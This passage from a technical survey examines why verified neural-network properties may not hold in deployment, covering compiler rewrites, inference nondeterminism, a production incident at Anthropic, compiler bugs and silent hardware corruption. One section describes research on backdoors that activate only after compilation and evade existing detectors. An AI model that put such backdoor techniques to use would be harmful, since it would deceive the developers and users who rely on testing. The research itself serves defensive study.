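Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network that a verifier analyses and the program that runs. The verifier proves properties of f*, the version of the network exported to ONNX, but the product may run the original network f or a compiled version of f. There is no translation back from f* to f. Most publications on verification assume that what holds for f* also holds for f.

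Developers still do much of the export by hand, and nobody verifies the result. ONNX has no formal semantics, so it can be unclear whether an export is wrong. The ONNX documentation refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for the details of some operators, and these are large programs that change over time. VNN-LIB, the language most verifiers use for properties, has no formal semantics either.

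A working group in the ONNX community has started to write a profile of the format for safety-related systems, work that Cordeiro and colleagues called "embryonic" in 2025. Precise definitions would at least let developers determine whether an exporter or a compiler has a bug. They would not by themselves ensure that a compiled network keeps a proven property, because ONNX also leaves out the order of operations. For example, a formula for convolution specifies which products to add, but not in what order.

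Some of these omitted details matter a great deal. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For scores of 1,000 and 999, the exponentials are too large for even a 64-bit number, so a program that uses the formula as written fails. Subtracting 1,000 from both scores doesn't change the exact answer and gives the correct probabilities, about 0.73 and 0.27. Many libraries do this, but a user has to read a library's source code to find out whether it does.

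### Rewrites that are exact only in real arithmetic

Deep-learning compilers gain much of their speed by fusing layers, so that the chip does not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example. The original network computes

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

and the compiler replaces this with

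0.1x + 0.2

In real arithmetic, the two expressions are equal. In 32-bit arithmetic with x = 10, neither gives exactly 1.2. The first gives about 1.19999993 and the second about 1.20000005, if the compiler also computes the new constant in 32 bits.

The table separates rewrites like this one, which are exact in real arithmetic, from plain bugs.

| What the software does | In real arithmetic | In floating point |
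|---|---|---|
| Fuses layers and combines their weights | No change | Slightly different weights, fewer roundings |
| Reorders a sum | No change | Different rounding errors |
| Switches to another convolution algorithm | No change | Different rounding errors, often larger with Winograd |
| Processes more inputs in one batch | No change | Possibly a different order of summation |
| Keeps more precision than the program asked for | No change | Missing roundings, including deliberate ones |
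| Exports an operator with the wrong settings | Different function | Bug |
| Lets an index overflow | Different function | Bug |
| Reuses compiled code that no longer fits the model | Different function | Bug |

Extra precision can break a program that relies on rounding. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from XLA, Google's compiler for its machine-learning chips, TPUs. A program converted a 32-bit number x to 16 bits and back, then subtracted the result from x to find the rounding error. For x = 0.1, the answer should be about 0.000024. The compiler kept x in a 32-bit register and skipped both conversions, so the program computed x − x and got zero for every number.

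The answer is also zero in real arithmetic, where changing the number format has no effect. A verifier that ignores rounding would therefore get the same result as the compiled program, although the programmer wanted a different one.

Whether a certificate still holds after these rewrites depends on the verifier. Murray's error bound holds for every order of addition, so reordering a sum does not invalidate a certificate that uses it. Fusing layers changes the weights, so the verifier should check the fused network. The Winograd algorithm multiplies different numbers from those in the original sum, so a bound for an ordinary dot product does not cover it.

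### How much do platforms differ?

Compilation changes the scores of ordinary image classifiers only slightly. Chen and colleagues ran three networks before and after compiling them with three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime), on a CPU and a GPU. On 100 random test images per network, compilation always changed the scores, but never by more than 10^−6, and it never changed the chosen class.

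As with quantisation, a margin of more than twice the largest change, here 2 × 10^−6, would be enough if that limit held for every input, but a sample of 100 images cannot show that it does.

Inference software may not behave the same way twice, even on one machine. In 2023, Schlögl and colleagues reported that the choice of convolution algorithm on GPUs was non-deterministic. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, who describe this work, the software might use explicit loops, matrix multiplication, Winograd or Fourier transforms. PyTorch and Keras offer ways to make this choice deterministic, but ONNX Runtime does not.

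Cordeiro and colleagues also cite two much larger differences. One group found a 2.9% difference in accuracy when they repeated the same training run on different platforms, and another found a 6% difference across a whole image-recognition pipeline. But the first figure includes the effects of training and the second includes camera noise and image processing, so neither measures the difference for a fixed network given identical inputs.

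### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Small differences matter more in language models because each token they generate becomes part of the input for the next. If rounding changes one token, every token after it can change too.

Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random. At a setting called temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers from Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. The most common answer appeared 78 times.

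All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The difference was harmless at that point, but it shows how a near-tie between two tokens can change the rest of an answer.

Thinking Machines found that the kernels language models use to produce text normally add numbers in a fixed order, so the same batch of requests gives the same bits every time. It concluded that this variation does not come from GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation.

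The cause is the changing batch size. A server processes many users' requests together, and its kernels divide the work according to the number of requests. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add their partial results, which changes the order of summation. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

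Thinking Machines multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669.25, although repeating either calculation gave the same result each time. The example exaggerates the effect because it adds thousands of products, each as large as a million, that mostly cancel.

A proof about the deployed model therefore has to cover every batch size the server might use, and a test at one batch size covers only that size.

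### A production failure at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models complained that the answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), there were three overlapping causes. One was a routing error that sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the other two affected the choice of tokens on TPUs. Anthropic also runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips and aims for the same quality on all three.

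The first TPU problem began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

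The second problem had a longer history. Claude computes a probability for every possible next token, then chooses at random among the most probable ones, usually those that make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. It calculated these probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format with only 8 bits of precision. The relevant part of a TPU works natively in 32 bits, so XLA's default settings let it carry out some of the operations in 32 bits.

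As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could disagree. Suppose one operation computes the highest probability as 0.3015 and another selects tokens with at least that probability. If the second operation uses the bf16 version of the same probability, about 0.3008, it selects none. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature 0 and added a workaround. They later concluded that the compiler had behaved as designed, since its settings allowed the extra precision.

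In late August 2025, they rewrote this code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a compiler bug. To save time, the code used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

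The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic also reported that a short program that reproduced the bug on TPUs gave the right answer on CPUs.

Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial deployments to small groups. These checks missed the faults partly because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as one bad token. User complaints did not point to one cause because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

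A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. The criticism is fair, because directly checking whether the code kept the most probable token would have been far more sensitive than a benchmark score. But the check would have triggered the bug only with the right batch size and configuration.

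Anthropic withdrew the new code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug there. It then switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision, which made the service slightly less efficient. Anthropic also promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its production systems.

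The second TPU problem was a bug in the code that selects a token after the network has computed its scores, so a large margin would not have protected a model from it. A correct proof about those scores would have remained true while the user received the wrong token.

### How common are silent compiler bugs?

Wrong outputs are among the most common serious problems in PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the 296 issues that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them, or about 19%, a compiled model gave wrong outputs without warning. Crashes of torch.compile accounted for 58.

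Li and colleagues then studied 116 confirmed bugs of this kind from a two-year period. Only a minority involved rounding. Of the 44 bugs in translating mathematical operations into low-level code, at most 19 came from numerical instability or a mismatch in precision. The largest group, with 25 bugs, came from mishandling operations that overwrite data in memory.

Some bugs appear only after repeated use. One model should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in six successive runs, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because the compiler had reused code that no longer matched the model's internal state. A proof or test that covers only one run would miss this. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) focuses on these bugs and lists 135 candidate reports from a search of public issues, not all of which will be real bugs.

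Existing testing tools miss most silent bugs. Li and colleagues tried five tools on a benchmark of known silent bugs, and together the tools detected 33.8%. Most tools compile a model and run it once, so they have little chance of finding code that goes wrong on a later run. A new tool that uses a language model to modify existing tests found 23 previously unknown bugs, and PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them.

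Google tests XLA much more heavily. Cano and colleagues count nearly 200,000 test cases for the TPU compiler, or more than a million executions across all supported systems. Even so, their search led to fixes for 142 bugs, and another 103 findings were under review in November 2026. The tests had missed these bugs because there are too many possible combinations of operations, array sizes and compiler settings to test them all. In one sample from Google's data centres, more than 40% of the compiled programs contained over 10,000 operations.

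Many of the bugs were ordinary programming mistakes. In one, the compiler stored an array position in an 8-bit integer, which can hold only 256 different values, so a program that changed position 5 of a 300-element array also changed position 261. Other bugs reached customers. One, in the fusion of a convolution with a sum, worsened a customer's evaluation metrics by a factor of 100, and another made a search system silently lose about 30% of its top-ranked results.

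These counts do not measure how likely a given compiled network is to be wrong. Google's engineers used AI agents for much of the search and steered them away from crashes and towards silent errors. Many of the bugs need unusual inputs or settings. But verification that assumes the compiler is correct relies on a program in which people keep finding such errors.

### Backdoors that appear on compilation

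An attacker can also exploit a compiler that has no bug. Chen and colleagues built image classifiers that behave normally until an unmodified compiler processes them. The compiled classifiers then assign the attacker's class to images with a small pattern in the corner. The models amplify the tiny rounding differences that compilation introduces, but only on images that contain the pattern.

The researchers tested six models with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the pattern produced the attacker's class no more often than random guessing would, and four backdoor detectors found nothing suspicious. After compilation, the pattern worked on 96.6% to 100% of images, depending on the model and compiler. The compiled and uncompiled models agreed on more than 99.9% of clean images, so a developer comparing them on ordinary data would have seen almost no difference.

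The attack can also target a single combination of compiler and hardware. One model's backdoor pattern succeeded 99.79% of the time when the model was compiled for a GPU with PyTorch's compiler, but the backdoor didn't work with any of the five other combinations.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, none of them known to have been tampered with. In 31 of them, they found "natural triggers", input features that make the compiled and uncompiled versions disagree. To find these triggers, they first searched for inputs on which the model's top two scores were almost equal, so the cases are closer to Jia and Rinard's borderline images than to a planted backdoor. The triggers show that compilation can change a widely used model's decision when someone looks for the right input, but they do not mean that the 31 models are dangerous.

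### Proving the rewrite rules

One remedy is to prove that each of the compiler's rewrite rules is correct for every network it might be applied to. For example, XLA has a rule for the running totals of a list that repeats one number, c. The totals are c, 2c, 3c and so on, so the compiler can multiply c by 1, 2, 3 and so on instead of adding.

The rule is correct, but Cano and colleagues found that XLA applied it too broadly. One program converted 1.75 to an integer, which gives 1, and then computed running totals. XLA ignored the conversion, so the program returned 1.75, 3.5 and so on instead of 1, 2 and so on. An attempt to prove the rule as XLA applied it would have failed and exposed the missing condition.

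Whether such a proof succeeds depends on the arithmetic it uses. In real arithmetic, which has no rounding, it would fail for XLA's faulty rule for running totals but succeed for the removal of a conversion to 16 bits. In exact floating-point arithmetic, it would fail for both, but also for most reordering and fusion, which make compiled code fast. A more useful theorem would give a limit on how far the rewritten program's results can differ from the original's. A verifier could then subtract that limit from the margin.

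Proved rules would also cover only part of the compiler. Of the bugs Google found, 25% were in the stage that simplifies and rewrites whole operations, where such rules mostly apply. Another 43% were in the later stage that generates instructions for the TPU's main cores. Covering both stages would require a proof of the whole translation, like the one for CompCert, a C compiler.

### Checking each compiled program

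Another approach is to check each program the compiler produces. If a check could prove that a compiled program's scores stay within a small, known distance of the original's on every permitted input, bugs elsewhere in the compiler would not matter. The check would have to be repeated for every new network, compiler version and chip.

Google does a weaker version of this, based on testing. Its tool splits a large program into pieces and runs each compiled piece on a TPU with suitable inputs. It compares the output with that of an unfused version and, if the two differ, with that of a slower reference program on a CPU. Google also added a check to the system that searches daily for faster compiler settings. That system already runs each candidate program, so comparing the outputs takes almost no extra computation.

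Rounding makes small differences unavoidable, so the comparison needs a tolerance. A loose tolerance can hide a real bug, but tightening it too far produces false alarms, and Cano and colleagues warn that a false-alarm rate of even 5% makes engineers stop paying attention. To limit false alarms, their reference program imitates details of the TPU's arithmetic, such as how it approximates exponentials and replaces numbers very close to zero with zero.

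The check can also change the result. When engineers split the fused code that had skipped the 16-bit conversions, the chip had to store the intermediate value in 16-bit memory. This restored the missing rounding, and the bug disappeared. Google's tool avoids this by running the original code and pausing the chip to read intermediate values from its registers.

Even a careful comparison of a compiled model with the uncompiled one covers only the inputs tested. The classifiers that Chen and colleagues built would probably pass, because their compiled and uncompiled versions behave almost identically on inputs without the trigger.

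### Fixing the order of operations

Bitwise determinism removes variation between runs. Thinking Machines achieved it for a language-model server by writing kernels that add the terms for each request in the same order, whatever the batch size. For matrix products, the company used one kernel configuration for all sizes, which was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

The attention layers needed more care because they sum contributions from all the earlier tokens in a text. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and use a different number of groups when it is busy. The new kernel always uses groups of 256, so it divides the same 1,000 tokens into three full groups and a last group of 232, regardless of the server's load.

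With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests and the deterministic version took 42, or about 60% longer. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimising the deterministic version, so the slowdown could shrink.

However, bit-for-bit agreement can help in reinforcement learning, where one program generates a model's answers and another uses them to train it. Differences in rounding between the two can destabilise training. When Thinking Machines made the two programs agree bit for bit, training ran smoothly. Without this or a statistical correction, the model's performance collapsed partway through.

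With deterministic kernels, a verifier has to consider only one order of operations, and a counterexample remains valid when someone runs it again. Determinism would also block attacks that depend on the batch size. But the kernels guarantee identical bits only on the same hardware and software versions, so an upgrade can still change the results. The repeatable answer can also be wrong, since a deterministic compiler bug produces the same wrong output every time. If the bits change between runs on a system that should be deterministic, one possible cause is a faulty chip.

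## How often does data-centre hardware give wrong answers without warning?

A single device almost never gives a wrong answer without warning, but large operators see it happen regularly. Published figures suggest that very roughly one data-centre processor in a thousand has a defect that makes it compute wrongly without raising an error. Companies that train language models on 10,000 or more chips have reported a case every week or two. The true rates are probably higher, since operators can count only the errors they notice.

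### What goes wrong in the chip

A particle from a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a healthy chip. The damage is temporary, and rerunning the program gives the right answer. A defective circuit stays defective. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) lists several causes of such defects. The design may fail in some rare state, or a manufacturing flaw may leave a transistor weak. A part that passed its factory tests may fail after a few weeks or months, and heavily used circuits can wear out before the rest of the chip. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds running chips at aggressive voltages and frequencies as another cause.

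A defect may cause errors only with certain numbers. For example, a simple circuit adds binary numbers from right to left. When it adds 1 to 0111 to get 1000, the carry has to travel through three digits to reach the leftmost one. Adding 1 to 1000 gives 1001, with no carry. If a weak transistor slows the carry down, the chip may read the first result too early and get it wrong, but it will still get the second one right.

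Dixit and colleagues traced files missing from a database at Meta to one core of one processor. A program that decompressed files used a power function to calculate their sizes. On that core, the whole-number part of 1.1^53 always came out as 0 instead of 156, although 1.1^52 correctly gave 142. The program treated files with a calculated size of 0 as empty and skipped them. The machine's logs showed nothing wrong.

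Faults also depend on the instruction, because different instructions use different circuits. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU in which one execution unit multiplied the same matrices wrongly with its matrix circuits but correctly with its vector circuits. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) warns that small changes to code can therefore cause large shifts in reliability. If a compiler picks a different instruction, the program may start using a broken circuit even if the compiler's rewrite is correct.

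Error-correcting memory does not catch wrong results computed by a faulty processor. It stores a few check bits alongside each number and uses them to detect whether a bit has flipped by the time the processor reads the number back. This works well against particle strikes. Dixit and colleagues cite an estimate of 50,000 failures per billion hours for one unprotected memory, or one every 2.3 years, and error correction cuts this by a factor of 1,000. But if a faulty multiplier computes 2 × 3 = 5, the memory stores 5 with the correct check bits for 5, so the check passes and the program reads back the wrong number.

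A faulty circuit usually does more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports simulations of faults in a GPU's individual logic gates, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. Some faults turned the result into zero, infinity or an invalid number. When the result just had wrong bits, there was usually more than one.

### What operators found in their processors

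Google and Meta drew attention to the problem in 2021. Google's engineers called the affected cores "mercurial" and reported a few of them per several thousand machines. These cores had all passed the manufacturer's tests.

Meta ran many tests on hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors. That suggests about one machine in 1,000, although counts this rough would fit anything from one in 200 to one in several thousand. Dixit and colleagues point out that earlier studies, which injected artificial faults, had put the rate of silent errors at one in a million. Those studies mostly modelled particle strikes, which probably explains much of the difference.

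In 2023, Alibaba published *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, a study of more than a million processors. About 3.6 in every 10,000 gave silent errors, and tests caught most of the faulty ones before they entered service. All three companies counted defective parts, so their figures don't measure how often an ordinary program got a wrong answer.

### What interrupted the big training runs

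Training a large language model exposes defective chips unusually well because thousands of chips work in lockstep for weeks, and a wrong number from one quickly spreads to the rest. In *Gemini*, Google's Gemini Team (2023) called silent corruption extremely rare but expected it to affect training every week or two. The team trained its largest model in several data centres but did not give the total number of TPUs, so nobody outside Google can calculate a rate per chip.

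Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a fuller record, covering 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs with 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed six of them (1.4%) to silent corruption, an average of one every nine days, but listed silent corruption as a suspected rather than confirmed hardware problem.

A training step is one update of the model's weights. *Gemini 2.5* (Google's Gemini Team, 2025) describes a system that immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares the results from each device. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error. That is 0.015% of all steps, or about one confirmed bad step in 6,700. A single faulty chip can spoil several steps before the system removes it, so there would be fewer faulty chips than bad steps.

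Meta's latest figures come from a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, classify 678 unexpected interruptions and put 37 of them, or 5.5%, under "numerics/silent data corruption". That is four times the share in the Llama 3 run, but the category also includes runs that stopped because of invalid numbers, which can have causes other than silent data corruption. All 37 interruptions came from seven servers. Engineers took from several hours to several days to find the cause.

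### ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs

These records contain little information about the faulty devices themselves. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 GPUs that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had confirmed as defective. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads. The other 13 were found during training, sometimes through misleading symptoms. One GPU filled in a table wrongly, and the program crashed a few lines later, at a correct line of code. Engineers naturally look for a software bug first, and ByteDance's engineers often spent days or weeks doing so.

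Most of the faults appeared only after the GPUs had gone into service:

| When silent corruption first appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 25% |
| First two months | 25% |
| Within six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

Once a GPU had started to give wrong results, it usually got worse. The manufacturer's analysis suggests ageing, in which heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Some of the late cases may be older faults that no earlier workload had triggered, so the dates alone don't prove that ageing caused them. Either way, a test on delivery would have missed most of these GPUs.

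In four of the 23 GPUs, the first error appeared in a matrix multiplication. Zheng and colleagues tested these four in several number formats. Three failed in 32-bit floating point and three in 64-bit, but all four gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats. They suggest the likely reason is that circuits for higher precision are larger and have more parts that can fail. This is awkward for verification, because Murray's method of allowing for rounding has almost no downside in 64-bit arithmetic but certifies nothing in 16-bit. However, four GPUs are too few to establish a pattern, and the faulty matrix circuits that Lei and colleagues found were multiplying 16-bit numbers.

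The usual monitoring would not have exposed the defective GPUs, because their temperatures, clock speeds, status registers and memory error counts looked the same as those of healthy devices. The size of the errors was not a reliable sign of a defect either. Some GPUs gave very wrong results, but one was off by less than 0.001 in the tests, an error that later operations could easily hide.

To measure how often defective GPUs fail, ByteDance replayed the workload on which each GPU was first flagged and counted the replays with a wrong result. The failure rates ranged from 100% down to 10^−6%, or one replay in 100 million. A 95% chance of catching a GPU with the lowest rate would require about 300 million replays, which would take nine and a half years at one replay a second.

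This explains why standard tests miss most defective GPUs. By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, ByteDance's replay system, SDCHUNTER, had identified 40 defective GPUs. Hardware diagnostic tools detected only 30% of the confirmed cases, and a popular stress test called GPU-Burn detected 20%. The best offline method, which searches for inputs likely to expose a fault, detected 37.5%.

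However, these percentages probably understate how well the standard tests work. A GPU that fails one before deployment never joins the cluster, so the defective GPUs that remain are disproportionately the ones that such tests miss. SDCHUNTER's score of 100% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the list contains only GPUs that someone had confirmed were defective.

### Errors that nobody would have noticed

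Zheng and colleagues mostly began investigating after a visible problem, such as a crash or a strange jump in the training measurements. Lei and colleagues, who also worked with ByteDance, monitored calculations during training and confirmed suspicious results by recomputing them or comparing two runs of the same operation. Across 35 million GPU-hours, they confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three incidents caused a visible training failure. Without the monitoring, the other 15 might have gone unnoticed, at least until the same GPU caused a more serious problem.

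Every fault recurred on the same device, after between a few seconds and several days. None looked like a one-off error caused by a particle strike. One GPU passed all its offline tests after a reboot, then failed again a month later with the same underlying fault. A persistent defect may not cause an error on every run. On another faulty GPU, the same small training job went wrong once in 50 runs.

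Lei and colleagues later tested eight of the faulty machines with the manufacturer's diagnostics, which take hours and detected only two of the eight. They attribute the low detection rate to the same selection effect, since all eight had passed strict tests before entering the cluster. An earlier study at ByteDance had put the rate at about 70%.

One of the eight machines had a memory fault. A single bit of a stored number flipped between two stages of training, and error correction did not catch it. Zheng and colleagues had ruled out memory as the source of corruption in their cases, so error-correcting memory seems very reliable but not perfect.

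### Why the published rates do not line up

The reports count different things, and each method misses different errors.

| Report | Unit of count | Likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | Processors that failed Meta's tests | Defects that the tests did not trigger |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions | Errors that did not stop the run |
| *Gemini 2.5* | Training steps that a repeat showed to be wrong | Steps with normal-looking measurements |
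| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions, then servers | Errors that did not stop the run |
| Zheng and colleagues | Confirmed defective GPUs | GPUs that never raised suspicion |
| Lei and colleagues | Confirmed incidents, then GPUs | Errors in unmonitored operations |

Converting to GPU-hours brings some of the figures closer together, but this is partly a coincidence. The Llama 3 run used about 21 million GPU-hours, so its six interruptions amount to one per 3.5 million. ByteDance's 18 incidents amount to one per 1.9 million, but if Lei and colleagues had counted only visible failures, as Meta did, their rate would have been one per 12 million. Even that comparison is rough, because removing a faulty GPU early prevents failures it would have caused later.

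The rate also falls as operators remove faulty hardware. Lei and colleagues found 13 of their 18 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as faulty GPUs left the pool. A new cluster could therefore have a much higher rate than one that engineers have monitored for months, although ByteDance's late failures suggest that the rate would never fall to zero.

Undetected cases lower all of these counts. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) argues that the most damaging errors may be missing from the record, because a permanent fault can distort a model without producing an invalid number or any visible change in training. Lei and colleagues looked for cases their system had missed and found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the monitored operations. They also received repeated warnings about another GPU for a month, but no offline tool could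 reproduce its fault. They say they cannot rule out further undetected cases.

The counts can also be too high. Meta's six cases were only suspected, and its later category mixes silent corruption with other numerical trouble. Counting events instead of devices makes defective devices look more common than they are, as with the 37 interruptions that came from seven servers. ByteDance's two sets of faulty GPUs may overlap, so adding them together could count some devices twice.

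### From one device to 16,000

A defect rate of one device in 1,000 is consistent with Meta's processor figures. It is also consistent with the 13 faulty GPUs that Lei and colleagues found, if their 35 million hours came from a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs running for about five months. Alibaba's rate is about a third of that. Meta's seven bad servers would imply a rate of roughly one GPU in 4,600, if a single faulty GPU was the only cause of the problem in each server.

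With n devices, each defective with probability p, the expected number of defective devices is n·p. If defects are independent, the chance of having at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one device in 1,000 is defective, a training run on 16,000 devices would have 16 defective ones on average and is practically certain to have at least one. For a server with eight devices, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8%. If one device in 5,000 is defective, the training run would still have about three on average and a 96% chance of at least one, while the server's chance falls to 0.16%.

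Devices from the same production batch can share a flaw, so defects may not be independent. The expected number of defects across many servers would stay the same, but they would be concentrated in fewer servers. The rates come from data-centre chips under heavy, constant load, so they may not apply to a chip in a car or an aircraft.

A small verified network may need only one server, and its owner can reasonably hope that the hardware is sound. A company that runs the same network on 1,000 such servers should expect about eight of them to contain a defective device. The proof is the same for all 1,000, so it can't be used to find the defective servers, and standard diagnostics may not reveal them either.

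Even then, a defective device may not give this network wrong answers, because the network's program may never use the broken circuit, or may use it only with harmless values. ByteDance's range of replay rates shows how much this matters. For a randomly chosen server with a 0.8% chance of containing a defective device, the chance of a wrong result on a given run is 0.8% if such a device spoils every run, but 8 in 100 billion if it spoils one run in 100 million.

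## What do wrong values do to a model in training and in use?

Most single errors do a neural network no visible harm, but a few wreck it. In experiments on language models, one flipped bit usually leaves the answer unchanged, and models trained on faulty machines mostly end up about as accurate as models trained on fault-free ones. The outcome depends largely on how big the wrong value is and what the network computes from it next.

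For a proof, errors in use are more serious than errors in training. A verifier analyses the final weights, so its certificate holds for those weights even if a faulty chip helped to produce them, though the network may be worse than it should be. When a chip computes wrongly in use, it performs a different calculation from the one the certificate covers. Training errors can also matter for guarantees that depend on how the network was built, such as those from the orthogonal matrices of Hu and colleagues. An error could spoil the structure that the guarantee relies on, so someone has to check that structure in the final weights.

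### One bit, very different errors

Flipping the lowest bit of the significand in the 32-bit floating-point number 0.5 changes its value by about 6 × 10^−8, which is no worse than a rounding error. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the top exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10^38, half the largest number the format can hold.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give the general rule. Number the exponent bits from 0 upwards. If bit j is 0, flipping it multiplies the value by

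2^(2^j)

and if the bit is 1, flipping it divides the value by the same factor. For the top bit of a 32-bit number, j is 7 and the factor is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, including most weights in a typical network, so flipping it usually makes a value enormous. In larger numbers the bit is 1, and flipping it turns 3 into a number very close to 0. Numbers from 1 up to 2 are an exception, since the flip turns 1 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"), which marks an invalid result and makes the result of almost any later calculation that uses it NaN too.

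The number format affects how likely a bit flip is to cause a large error. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format, so half of its bits can change a value's scale. The older 16-bit format, float16, has only five exponent bits, so a flip can change a value's scale by a factor of at most 2^16, or 65,536. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a flip can move it by at most half its range.

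### How a network hides an error or spreads it

If a fault turns a value into −10^38, a ReLU replaces it with 0, which may have been the right answer anyway, but it passes +10^38 on unchanged. The next matrix product spreads the error, because each of its outputs is a sum over all the inputs. Quantised networks limit the damage by clipping values to a fixed range, which replaces the huge value with the top of the range.

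Normalisation can hide a wrong value while damaging the correct ones. Language models regularly rescale their intermediate values, often by dividing each list of values by its root mean square. Suppose a list has 4,096 values, all equal to 1, and an error turns one of them into 10. The root mean square rises to about 1.01, so the other values shrink by only 1%. If the error turns the value into 1,000,000 instead, the root mean square is about 15,625. The wrong value shrinks to 64, which looks harmless, but every correct value shrinks to 0.000064, and the list loses nearly all its information.

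The attention layers of a language model have a similar weak point. They score how relevant each earlier token is and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. An error that makes one score very negative removes only that token, but an error that makes it very large gives that token all the weight, so the rest of the text has no effect at that point.

### Training on machines known to be faulty

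Researchers usually have to simulate hardware faults, because operators remove faulty machines when they find them. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues instead used 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they computed wrongly. They paired each one with a healthy machine and ran the same training job on both. The XLA compiler fixed the order of operations, so healthy machines produced identical results and any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

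The first test compared the output of each attention and feed-forward block on a faulty machine with the correct output, then overwrote the faulty machine's values with the correct ones so errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the values from the attention blocks were wrong on average, while on three others the rate was below one in a billion. The errors came in bursts with long quiet periods between them, and some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100.

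The second comparison looked at gradients, the lists of numbers the training program uses to adjust each weight. This time the researchers corrected the faulty machine only at the end of each training step. Even on the worst machine, the error never exceeded 5.1% of the size of the true gradient.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the machines train without correction. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, followed almost the same curve on every machine, but the weights steadily drifted apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, then began to drift about as fast as the others. Machines with frequent, large errors drifted about as fast as machines with rare, small ones. They conclude that the errors only trigger the drift, which training then amplifies.

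They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, CosmosQA, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.79%. Fourteen of the fifteen faulty machines produced models that scored within about one percentage point of that, and the other produced a model that scored 0%. That model's loss had jumped shortly before training ended. On two other machines, the loss jumped similarly earlier in training but recovered.

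Models with similar accuracy can still behave differently. On a set of maths questions, models trained on 11 of the faulty machines were about as accurate as the healthy machine's model but disagreed with it on 32% to 42% of the answers. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine had a larger effect, changing 57% of the answers. A test or proof for one of these models is therefore little evidence of how another will behave.

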